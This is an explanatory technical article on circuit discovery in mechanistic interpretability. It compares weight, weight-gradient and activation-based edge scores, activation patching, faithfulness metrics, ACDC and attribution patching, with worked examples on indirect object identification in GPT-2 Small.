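# Finding circuits in neural networks by scoring edges: weight, weight-gradient and activation-based scores compared

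## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to score its edges?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that reproduces one of the network's behaviours when the rest is disabled. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms a trained network has learned by examining its internal parts. Researchers found the early circuits in language models by hand, one experiment at a time. Most automated methods instead score every connection in the network by how much it matters to the behaviour, and keep the connections that score highest. Different ways of computing the score can pick out different circuits in the same network.

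### Inside a network

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input to the network. The neuron's output is called its activation and varies with the network's input.

A gradient is a collection of derivatives, each giving the rate at which one final number, such as the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), would change if a weight or an activation changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives all of these rates, so gradients take little compute. However, they only describe the effects of small changes, and cutting a connection is usually a larger change.

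Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, for each token position. Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors at that position and earlier ones, and the better the match, the more of the matching position's "value" vector it copies over. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers are blocks of ordinary neurons that process each position separately. Heads and MLP layers both take their input from the residual stream and add their output back into it. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

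### The computation graph at two grains

A computation graph represents the network as nodes and directed edges, where an edge means that one node's output is part of another node's input. The researcher chooses what counts as a node.

For language models, the usual nodes are whole attention heads and whole MLP layers. The residual stream is a running sum, so the input to any component is the original embedding of the text plus the outputs of all earlier components (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*). Every component therefore has an edge to every later one, even ten layers later. Researchers commonly give each head separate incoming edges for its query, key and value, as in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023).

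GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that is the standard test subject in this field, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer. The heads receive 31,320 permitted edges, the MLP layers 1,014 and the final output 157, for a total of 32,491. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports the same total.

At the finer grain, each node is one neuron and each edge is one weight. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) builds such a graph, with 18,240 edges, for a small network that computes shortest paths. GPT-2 Small has 124.5 million parameters, according to *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), so its neuron-level graph would be thousands of times larger than its head-level graph.

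An edge between two neurons has one weight and carries one number. In a transformer, an edge might instead run from an attention head in layer 3 to the query input of a head in layer 9. That edge carries a vector, which then passes through matrices with many thousands of entries. Because the edge has no single weight of its own, we are limited in which scores we can compute for it.

### A running example: indirect object identification

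Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of predicting the word that completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced IOI as a test case, and it has become one of the most studied tasks in the field.

To search for a circuit one needs a metric, a number that measures the behaviour. For IOI the usual choice is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this form, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 Small, and the right name came out ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. (A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".)

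Finding a circuit also requires a second input for comparison. The sentence above is the clean input, and the corrupted input is a matched sentence on which the model's behaviour changes. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, write "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", so that the right answer becomes "John". The choice of corruption changes what the comparison tests. In either pair, both sentences call for a name as the next word, so a component that only signals that a name comes next has much the same activation on both, and the comparison will miss it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, say that the corrupted input largely defines the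 task.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation tests whether a component matters by replacing its output with another value and measuring the change in the metric. Wang and colleagues used the component's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which erases the information about who gave what to whom but keeps the grammar. They argue against using zero because it is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average activation as a constant offset. Zero ablation also gave noisy results in their experiments.

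Another option is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another input, here the corrupted one. We first run the model on the corrupted sentence and store its activations. We then run it on the clean sentence, overwrite one activation with the stored value, let all the later layers recompute, and measure the logit difference. If it falls from 3.56 to 1, the component carried information that the model was using to choose between the names. To patch a single edge, we change only what one receiving node gets from one sender, and every other node still gets the sender's current output.

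Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the procedure also works in the opposite direction, with clean values in a corrupted run, and that the two directions test different things. Patching corrupted values into a clean run shows which components are necessary to maintain the behaviour, while patching clean values into a corrupted run shows which are sufficient to restore it. Suppose component C produces the right answer only if both A and B are working. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary, but restoring A alone doesn't bring the behaviour back because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, but corrupting A has no visible effect because B still works.

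That last case occurs in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, which consists of 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output. The researchers expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated all the name movers at once, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads, more or less idle until then, took over the copying. Someone relying on this experiment alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

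### When is a circuit faithful?

Patching one component at a time suggests which parts belong in a circuit. Testing the finished circuit means doing the reverse, and ablating everything else together. In the version that Hanna and colleagues use, the model runs on the clean input, each edge inside the circuit carries whatever its sender computes during that run, and each edge outside carries its corrupted value. A circuit is faithful if the full model's behaviour survives this treatment. They normalise the result as

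faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the metric for the circuit, b the metric for the full model on clean inputs and b′ the metric for the full model on corrupted inputs. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the corrupted run. Values above 1 are possible too. Some heads in GPT-2 Small push against the right name, and a circuit that omits them can beat the model it is supposed to explain, which is a defect if the aim is to describe what the model does.

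Researchers don't require a circuit's faithfulness to be exactly 1. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the simple difference between the circuit's performance and the model's, and their 26 heads came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, or 87% of its performance. Hanna and colleagues aim for at least 85% with 1–2% of the edges, and Tigges and colleagues for at least 80%. The score also depends on how the rest of the model is ablated. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small and reasonable-looking changes to the ablation procedure often change the score significantly.

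A faithful circuit is sufficient for the model's behavior but may leave out parts the model uses. If a model computes the same answer along two parallel routes, either route alone is faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added a criterion called completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when the same parts are removed from both. Their circuit did well on random removals but badly when they searched for removals that would expose differences.

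### Minimal and smallest

The whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit but a useless one, so a circuit should also be small. Definitions vary. Tigges and colleagues define a circuit as *the* minimal faithful subgraph, while Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, require only a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. "Minimal" can also mean either that no edge can be dropped without losing faithfulness, or that no smaller faithful circuit exists anywhere in the network.

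Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate these meanings with a toy network. It has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components that compute

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0.

The output is the XOR of all six. The XOR of two equal values is 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network computes x₂. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is faithful, and removing any one component makes it unfaithful. Without v₂, for example, nothing cancels v₃. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves {v₁}, which is still faithful. A method that tests only one removal at a time would stop at {v₁, v₂, v₃} and miss the smaller circuit {v₁}.

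A circuit may not be the smallest even if no group of its components can be removed without losing the behaviour. For example, the pair {v₂, v₄} is faithful, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂, and no part of it is faithful by itself. But it is twice the size of {v₁}, which is also faithful, and the two share no components. Below, "minimal" means that no single edge can be removed without losing the behaviour, and "smallest" means that no faithful circuit is smaller.

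The same problem arises with addition, which is more typical of what a network does than XOR. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván describe a node A that performs a task perfectly, next to two nodes that always output −1 and +1. Removing only one of the constant nodes makes the sum wrong, but removing both changes nothing because they cancel. If the two are treated as a single node, that node is superfluous. Whether a circuit counts as minimal therefore depends partly on how finely the graph divides the network into nodes.

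### From search to scores

A graph with n edges has 2ⁿ possible subsets of edges. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small, that is about 10⁹⁷⁸⁰ candidate circuits, each of which would need its own faithfulness test. Even if the circuit's size were known in advance, there would be too many candidates to test. For another task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm kept 68 edges, and there are around 10²¹⁰ ways to choose 68 edges from this graph. Better exact methods are unlikely to make the search feasible in general, because *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proved many versions of the problem intractable.

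The usual solution is to score every edge, then use the scores to choose which edges to keep. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes the simplest version, which sorts the scores and keeps the top k edges. Other methods keep every edge that scores above a threshold, or build the circuit backwards from the output. All of these methods need 32,491 scores, one per edge, instead of 10⁹⁷⁸⁰ tests.

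Scoring edges one at a time assumes that the importance of a set of edges follows from the importance of its members, each judged with the rest of the network intact. The backup heads show how this assumption can fail. If either of two edges is enough to sustain a behaviour, corrupting one at a time gives both a score near zero, so a method that keeps only high-scoring edges discards both and the behaviour disappears. This would happen even if each edge's effect were measured exactly, and most scores only approximate it.

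The scores fall into three families:

- A **weight score** uses the trained weights alone, for example the absolute value of the weight on an edge, and so gives the same ranking for every task.
- A **weight-gradient score** is the derivative of the metric or loss with respect to the edge's weight, that is, how sensitive the behaviour is to a slight change in that weight.
- An **activation-based score** depends on how the edge's activation changes between the clean and the corrupted input, and measures by patching, or estimates with a gradient, what that change does to the metric.

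Only activation-based scores apply directly to edges between heads and layers. He and colleagues note that weight and weight-gradient scores are normally ill-defined for these edges, because each edge stands for many weights. In their neuron-level graph, each edge is a single weight, so they could compute all three scores for the same 18,240 edges.

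## How do weight, activation and gradient enter the score of a single connection?

When each node in the graph is a single neuron, every edge has one weight and carries one number, so each score can be written in one line of algebra. These formulas account for much of the disagreement between the scores. The effect of patching an edge is roughly the product of the connection's weight, the change in the sender's activation, and the metric's sensitivity to the receiver. The weight score and the weight-gradient score each leave out part of this product.

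### Deriving the scores

Take an edge with weight W. The neuron at its sending end has activation z on the clean input and z′ on the corrupted one. The receiving neuron adds up whatever arrives, so its input is

s = Wz + (contributions of the other edges) + a constant

Let d be the derivative of the metric with respect to s, measured on the clean input. If d is 3, raising s by 0.01 raises the metric by about 0.03.

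To patch the edge, we give this receiver z′ in place of z. The edge then delivers Wz′ instead of Wz, which changes s by W(z′ − z), and so

effect of patching ≈ W(z′ − z)d

To zero the edge, we let it deliver nothing, and s changes by −Wz:

effect of zeroing ≈ −Wzd

Zeroing the weight has the same effect as zeroing the activation that this receiver gets. Both formulas are first-order estimates, like the one Syed and colleagues derive for patching. They are exact only if the metric changes linearly between the old and new values of s.

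For the weight gradient, we leave the activations alone and ask what a slight change in W does. Raising W by a small amount raises s by z times that amount, so by the chain rule

weight gradient = zd

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) gives the same result for a whole layer. The matrix of weight gradients is the outer product of the layer's inputs and the derivatives at its outputs, so each entry is one sender's activation times one receiver's derivative. A layer that joins 64 neurons to 64 others has 4,096 weights, but for a single input vector, one number per neuron (128 in total) determines all their gradients.

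The weight-gradient score of an edge therefore depends on the two neurons it joins, not on its weight. Even an edge with zero weight, which transmits no signal on any input, scores highly if its sender is very active and the metric is sensitive to its receiver.

The score also omits the contrast between z and z′. The corrupted input can still affect the score indirectly, because He and colleagues differentiate a loss that compares the network's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs. If we hold the corrupted output fixed as a target, it influences d, but all edges into the same receiver share d. Their ranking relative to each other therefore depends only on how active each sender is on the clean input.

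The weight score keeps only W. Using it amounts to assuming that every sender's activation changes by the same amount and that the metric is equally sensitive to every receiver.

### Nudging a weight and removing it

To estimate the effect of changing a weight, we multiply its gradient by the change. Removing an edge changes its weight by −W, which gives −Wzd, the zeroing estimate above. Using the weight gradient alone amounts to adding the same small amount to each weight and comparing the results. This is useful for training, where we need to find where a small adjustment would help, but a connection can be very sensitive to adjustment and still contribute little at present.

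*DADP* (Deshpande, 2026), a method for removing connections while a network trains, scores each connection by the average size of zd. A theorem in the paper equates this score with the first-order effect of zeroing the weight, divided by the size of the weight. Dividing by the weight makes some sense here, because training continues after each cut and a weight that is small now may grow. In a circuit search the weights are fixed, so an edge with a small weight does deliver little.

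Differentiating with respect to a gate on the connection, rather than its weight, gives the product Wzd directly. To prune networks before training them, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, attached a gate c to each connection, equal to 1 if the connection is present and 0 if absent, so that the edge delivers cWz. Measuring the effect of closing each gate would take one run of the network per connection, so they instead took the derivative with respect to c at c = 1, which a single backward pass computes for all connections. That derivative is Wzd, and *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) notes that the gate score can be rewritten as the weight's gradient times its value. Lee and colleagues warn against confusing it with the plain weight gradient, because the gate derivative measures the effect of changing the weight by a percentage, whereas the weight gradient measures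 the effect of adding a fixed amount to it.

The difference matters because the scale of a neuron's activation is partly arbitrary. Take a neuron that passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we multiply its incoming weights and its constant by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its activation becomes ten times as large, but every outgoing edge delivers the same value as before, and the network computes the same function. The weight scores of those outgoing edges fall tenfold and their weight-gradient scores rise tenfold, while Wzd and W(z′ − z)d stay the same. These two products therefore have a theoretical advantage, since a change of units inside a network shouldn't change its circuit.

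Experiments on language models also suggest that neither the weight nor the gradient alone is a good substitute for their product. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, zeroed tiny numbers of weights in three models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In the smallest model, zeroing about 1,500 weights (one in two million) with extreme gradient-times-weight scores brought accuracy on most of the tests close to zero. Choosing by weight alone or by gradient alone did less damage. Another model, after losing 8,000 weights chosen by the product, answered a word problem about a boy called Greg by repeating "Greg", but it still solved the problem when the weights were chosen by either factor alone. Gradient-times-weight is supposed to predict the effect of zeroing a weight, and here it found more damaging weights than either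 factor did. But weights that can break a model needn't form a circuit that can run by itself.

### Four edges, four rankings

Suppose four edges, A, B, C and D, enter one receiving neuron, and the metric is that neuron's input, so d = 1 everywhere and the estimates are exact. The edges are ranked by the absolute value of each score.

| Edge | W | z | z′ | Weight score (size of W) | Weight gradient, zd | Gradient-times-weight, Wzd | Activation-based, W(z′ − z)d | Exact effect of patching | Exact effect of zeroing |
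|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | +6 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Top two** | | | | C, B | A, D | D, A | B, D | B, D | D, A |

Each score ranks a different edge first. C has by far the largest weight, but its sender is nearly inactive on both inputs. A has the highest weight-gradient score because its sender is very active, although the edge's weight of 0.1 passes on only a tenth of that activity. Multiplying the weight-gradient score by the weight corrects this and moves D ahead of A.

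Edge B's sender is inactive on the clean input, so the weight gradient and the effect of zeroing are both zero. On the corrupted input, the sender activates and adds 6 to the metric. The clean behaviour therefore depends on that neuron staying inactive, but no score built only from clean activations can detect this, whatever the weight.

Edge A, by contrast, contributes 1 to the metric on both inputs, much as a component that signals "a name comes next" would on both sentences of an IOI pair. Zeroing A removes that contribution, while patching replaces 10 with 10 and changes nothing. A belongs in the circuit if we want everything the model uses to produce its output, but not if we want only what separates the clean input from the corrupted one.

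The test of the finished circuit depends on the same choice. The metric is 1 + 0 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5 on the clean input and 1 + 6 + 0.5 + 0 = 7.5 on the corrupted input, where it is higher, as a loss would be. We then keep the top two edges under each score and ablate the other two. The faithfulness formula given earlier uses the corrupted run as its zero point. For zero ablation, the zero point is the metric with all four edges zeroed, which is 0.

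| Edges kept | Scores that choose them | Metric, others patched | Faithfulness | Metric, others zeroed | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | Weight | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| A, D | Weight gradient; gradient-times-weight | 9.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 0.86 |
| B, D | Activation-based | 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.57 |

With patching, B and D reproduce the full model exactly, while A and D do worse than the corrupted run. With zeroing, A and D do better. An experiment that scores edges for one kind of ablation and evaluates the circuit with another therefore puts the score at a disadvantage. Comparing only the top two edges can also hide differences between scores. Here the weight gradient and gradient-times-weight choose the same pair, although they disagree about the order and their scores for A differ by a factor of ten.

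### Matching a score to an ablation

Zeroing and patching are two cases of one formula. If ablation replaces the sender's activation with some reference value r, the estimated effect is

W(r − z)d

Setting r = 0 gives the zeroing estimate, which is gradient-times-weight with the sign reversed. Setting r = z′ gives the activation-based score, and setting r to the sender's average activation gives an estimate of mean ablation. Patching clean values into a corrupted run swaps z and z′ and requires a new d, measured on the corrupted input. No choice of r gives the plain weight gradient for every edge, because the factor W always remains.

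A method's name does not reliably indicate which of these it computes. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) writes edge attribution patching as an edge's activation times its gradient, with no corrupted input. This is the r = 0 form, although the method is usually associated with patching. The paper's formula for the refined version does include the difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

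Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, apply all three factors to individual weights of a transformer with about 416 million parameters, which they trained to predict the next step of short formal proofs. A weight's score is the product of the weight, the difference between the sender's clean and counterfactual activations, and the downstream gradient averaged over 20 points between the two inputs. To check the scores, they zeroed the 10,000 highest-ranked weights. In 16 of 18 cases, covering nine tasks and two versions of the model, this raised the loss more than zeroing random weights from the same matrices.

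In the other two cases the loss fell. Sheng and Fu point out that ranking by absolute value can select connections with opposing effects. Another possible reason is that their score estimates the effect of patching, while their check zeroes the weights. An edge like B would rank near the top but have no effect when its weight is zeroed. The 16 successes suggest that the two kinds of ablation often agree, but the check doesn't measure how well the score predicts the effect of patching.

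### When the network uses one weight many times

So far each weight has acted once. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so one weight has a separate z, z′ and d at each position. Katz and colleagues show that the weight gradient for a prompt is the sum of the products zd over all of its tokens. The other estimates add up in the same way, with W as a common factor:

- zeroing the weight at every position changes the metric by about −W × (sum of zd)
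- patching the edge at every position changes it by about W × (sum of (z′ − z)d).

Positive and negative terms can cancel in these sums. If z is 5 at two positions and d is +1 at one and −1 at the other, the weight gradient is zero, and so is gradient-times-weight. To first order, zero is the correct estimate of the effect of cutting the connection everywhere, since the effects at the two positions cancel. But it is a poor guide to whether the model uses the connection. If the circuit leaves out another edge that one of the two positions relies on, the effects may no longer cancel.

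Summing over positions can also inflate a score. An edge with an effect of 1 at each of 20 positions outranks an edge with an effect of 15 at a single position, though the second edge may be the decisive one. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured both cancellation and inflation for an activation-based score on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. To isolate cancellation, they ranked edges by signed sums and by sums of absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used one method on different subsets of the data. To isolate inflation, they compared sums of absolute values with each edge's largest value at any position, and found a difference of 17.5%, compared with a baseline of 3.6%. They therefore score each edge separately at each position, so that a circuit can include it at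 one token and leave it out at another.

Cancellation is sometimes a smaller problem. Makou and colleagues found that only 7–13% of the total absolute score cancelled across positions in five models. Between 64% and 74% of that total was at the position where the model makes its prediction, which probably left less elsewhere to cancel.

Image networks have the same issue, because they slide each kernel, a small grid of weights, across the picture. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, compared two scores that estimate the effect of zeroing a kernel. The first multiplies the kernel's output by its gradient at each image position and takes absolute values before averaging. The second is gradient-times-weight, where the gradient is already summed over positions, so positive and negative values can cancel. For 60 filters in each of several networks,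 they kept the highest-scoring kernels and checked how well each filter's activations on 2,000 images correlated with the originals. The two scores performed about equally, though the first did slightly better in some settings. Both did better than scoring kernels by the size of their weights.

A graph neural network applies the same neurons at every node of an input graph, such as every place on a map, so each connection has one score per node. He and colleagues average the signed scores over the nodes of each graph, then over many graphs, and then take the absolute value. Opposite effects at different nodes can therefore cancel here too. They note that other ways of pooling the scores would also work.

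### Why an edge between two heads has no weight to differentiate

In GPT-2 Small, the example edge from a layer-3 head to the query input of a layer-9 head has no trained weight of its own. The layer-3 head writes to the residual stream through an output matrix with 64 × 768 = 49,152 entries, and the layer-9 head reads from it through a query matrix of the same size. Every edge that leaves the layer-3 head shares its output matrix, and every edge into the layer-9 head's query shares the query matrix. The gradient for an entry of either matrix therefore mixes the effects of many edges, and setting the entry to zero would alter all of them. The only step between the two matrices is the addition in the residual stream, which has no trained weight.

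A connection through the residual stream can have a single weight if it has a single number at each end. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses transcoders, which are trained replacements for MLP layers. Each transcoder unit reads from the stream along one vector and writes to it along another. An earlier unit's contribution to a later one is its activation times the dot product of its writing vector with the later unit's reading vector. The dot product is the same for every input and serves as W. An attention head has 64 numbers at each end, so the same calculation for two heads gives a 64 × 64 table of weights.

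For heads, one can put a gate on the edge itself, as Lee and colleagues did for single weights. The gate is a coefficient on e, the vector that the edge delivers, and it normally equals 1 because the stream adds e unscaled. If d is now the vector of derivatives at the receiving input, the derivative with respect to the gate is the dot product e · d, and its negative estimates the effect of zeroing the edge. To estimate the effect of patching, edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces e with e′ − e, the corrupted vector minus the clean one, which gives (e′ − e) · d. Neither formula contains W because e is already the vector that arrives at the receiver.

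A neuron receives Wz from the neuron that sends to it, so the EAP formula for neurons needs to include the weight W. He et al. give this formula in its head-level form, as the change in the sender's activation times the gradient at the receiver. Taken literally, that is (z′ − z)d, which includes the contrast between the inputs but would give a connection of weight 0.01 the same score as one of weight 10.

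## How does attribution patching estimate the effect of cutting an edge?

Attribution patching uses one gradient calculation to estimate what would otherwise take a separate experiment for every edge. The experiment is edge patching. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, write it as simple arithmetic on the residual stream:

patched input of receiver = input of receiver − sender's current output + sender's corrupted output

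Each edge needs its own forward pass.

### ACDC: testing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, turns these experiments into a search. It starts with the whole graph and visits the nodes in order from the output back to the input. At each node, it takes the incoming edges in turn:

1. Cut the edge by making it carry its corrupted value. Edges cut earlier stay cut.
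2. Run the network and measure the KL divergence between its output probabilities and the full model's. This number is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.
3. If the cut raised the divergence by less than a threshold τ, make it permanent. If not, restore the edge.

The edges that remain at the end form the circuit.

ACDC leaves earlier cuts in place, so it tests most edges in a network that is already missing some. This partly helps when components are redundant. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer with two heads, either of which is enough to make an MLP layer output 1. Scoring each edge separately in the full network would discard the edges from both heads. ACDC cuts the first of the two edges it tests, which makes the other necessary, so it keeps that one. The resulting circuit works but contains only half of the mechanism, and the testing order determines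 which half. Order also mattered in a real two-layer model that continues repeated text, where Conmy and colleagues got better results by testing the heads of each layer in ascending order.

The threshold τ determines the size of the circuit. On IOI, τ = 0.0575 left nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Lowering τ to 0.00398 left 443 edges. This circuit included heads that lower the score of the correct name, which the smaller one had missed, but also several heads that the manual analysis had not identified. ACDC has no rule for choosing τ, so in practice people run it at many values.

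ACDC can use other metrics, such as the logit difference, but a circuit can then score higher than the full model. Some heads make the right answer less likely. Cutting them raises the logit difference, so the search tends to discard them. Some of the small IOI circuits that Conmy and colleagues found by optimising this metric had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. KL divergence avoids this problem because it is lowest when the circuit's output matches the model's exactly.

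The main drawback is the computation required. With 50 IOI sentences and a coarser graph that did not split heads into query, key and value, a run took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU. Runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. Larger models have more edges and slower forward passes. Bhaskar and colleagues say that ACDC cannot handle more than a few hundred examples or models with billions of parameters. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that even patching each component once can require a prohibitive amount of compute in the largest models.

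### Deriving the estimate

Let m(e) be the metric when an edge delivers the vector e. On the clean input the edge delivers e, and patching replaces it with e′, so the exact effect is m(e′) − m(e). A Taylor expansion writes m(e′) as the value at e, plus the slope at e times the distance moved, plus terms that depend on the square and higher powers of the distance:

m(e′) = m(e) + (e′ − e) · ∂m/∂e + higher-order terms

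If we drop the higher-order terms, we get the EAP score from the previous section:

effect of patching ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂m/∂e

Suppose an edge delivers (1, 2) on the clean input and (0, 4) on the corrupted one, and the derivative is (3, −1). The change is (−1, 2), and the score is −1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = −5. Corrupting the edge should therefore lower the metric by about 5.

It might seem that each edge needs its own derivative. But a receiver's input is a sum, s = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ, with one term per incoming edge. A small change to any one term changes s by exactly the same amount, so

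∂m/∂e₁ = ∂m/∂e₂ = … = ∂m/∂s

As Syed and colleagues explain, all edges entering the same input share one derivative. A backward pass computes all of these derivatives by applying the chain rule from the model's output back to its input.

The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward pass on the corrupted input stores every sender's output. The forward pass on the clean input stores the same outputs and computes the metric, and the backward pass differentiates that metric. GPT-2 Small has 157 senders (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers) and 445 receiving inputs (three for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the final output). We therefore need 157 difference vectors and 445 derivative vectors at each token position. Each of the 32,491 scores is the dot product of one difference and one derivative, summed over positions.

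### How much compute it saves

Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the approximation, counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much compute as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, has 1,200 heads. Patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as much compute as attribution patching. Nanda concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair to patching, since one could first patch each head at all positions together and then patch only the important heads position by position. By the same count, patching every edge of GPT-2 Small takes about 8,000 times as much compute as scoring every edge with EAP.

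The drawback is that the scores are strictly additive. If two edges into the same receiver have scores of −5 and +2, the estimated effect of corrupting both is −3, even if the edges interact strongly. Nanda notes that additivity is convenient because the scores of all the heads in a layer sum to the score of that attention layer. The scores of heads in different layers don't combine in this way, because the later head's output depends on the earlier one's. Bhaskar and colleagues object that EAP ignores how the presence or absence of other edges affects an edge's importance, whereas ACDC partly accounts for this.

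Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses to check with real patching. Missing an important component is therefore worse than flagging an unimportant one, because the later check can correct only a wrong flag. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the estimates were good for the outputs of individual heads but poor for the first MLP layer and for the residual stream as a whole, where patching makes a much larger change.

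### Signed scores, absolute scores and averages

With the formula above, a negative score means corrupting the edge should lower the metric, so the edge supports the behaviour. Syed and colleagues found mostly negative scores for edges from the name mover heads and mostly positive scores for edges from the heads that oppose the right name. Sign conventions vary. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the corrupted activation from the clean one, which reverses the sign. Hanna and colleagues also reverse it, by differentiating a loss equal to minus the metric.

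Like Syed and colleagues, Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score, because keeping only the edges that most support the right name would leave out the heads that make it less likely.

Scores from a single pair of inputs also reflect incidental details of wording, such as which names appear. Nanda found that GPT-2 Small has a constant bias towards "John" over "Mary" of about one logit, a third of its total logit difference on this task. Adding a second pair with the names swapped cancels this bias.

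Averaging over pairs can cancel effects that matter, as summing over token positions can. If corrupting an edge raises the metric by 2 on half of the pairs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the signed scores average 0 and the absolute scores average 2. The signed average estimates the edge's effect on average performance, while the absolute average shows how much the edge matters on individual inputs. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso average signed scores, whereas Syed and colleagues describe averaging absolute ones, so two implementations of "EAP" can rank the same edges differently.

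### An older score for whole heads

Scoring components with a gradient predates EAP. In 2019 Michel, Levy and Neubig proposed a head importance score for deciding which heads to remove from a transformer. They put a gate on each head's output, much as Lee and colleagues had done for single weights. The score is the absolute value of the loss's derivative with respect to the gate, averaged over inputs. That derivative equals the dot product of the head's output with the loss gradient at that output, so the score estimates how much zeroing the head would change the loss.

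Conmy and colleagues adapted this score as a baseline for ACDC. They replaced the head's output with the difference between its clean and corrupted outputs, and also scored queries, keys, values and MLP layers. They note that the result is the same as attribution patching, apart from the absolute value. The adapted score differs from EAP mainly in ranking nodes instead of edges. If two connected nodes both rank highly, the circuit includes the edge between them even if that edge doesn't matter.

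### The 2023 comparisons

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with this score and with subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the model's components. They treated circuits that researchers had found by hand as correct, and checked the edges each method kept against them. For each method, an ROC curve plots the share of correct edges recovered against the share of other edges included, as the method keeps more edges. The area under the curve is 1 if the method recovers every correct edge before it includes any other, and about 0.5 for a random ranking.

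Besides IOI, the tasks were Greater-Than, the year-completion task mentioned earlier, and Docstring, where a four-layer model without MLP layers has to continue a Python function's documentation with the right argument name. The table gives the areas for patching with corrupted activations.

| Task | Edges in hand-found circuit | Metric | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
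| IOI | 1,041 | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | 1,041 | Task metric | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | Task metric | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | 37 | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
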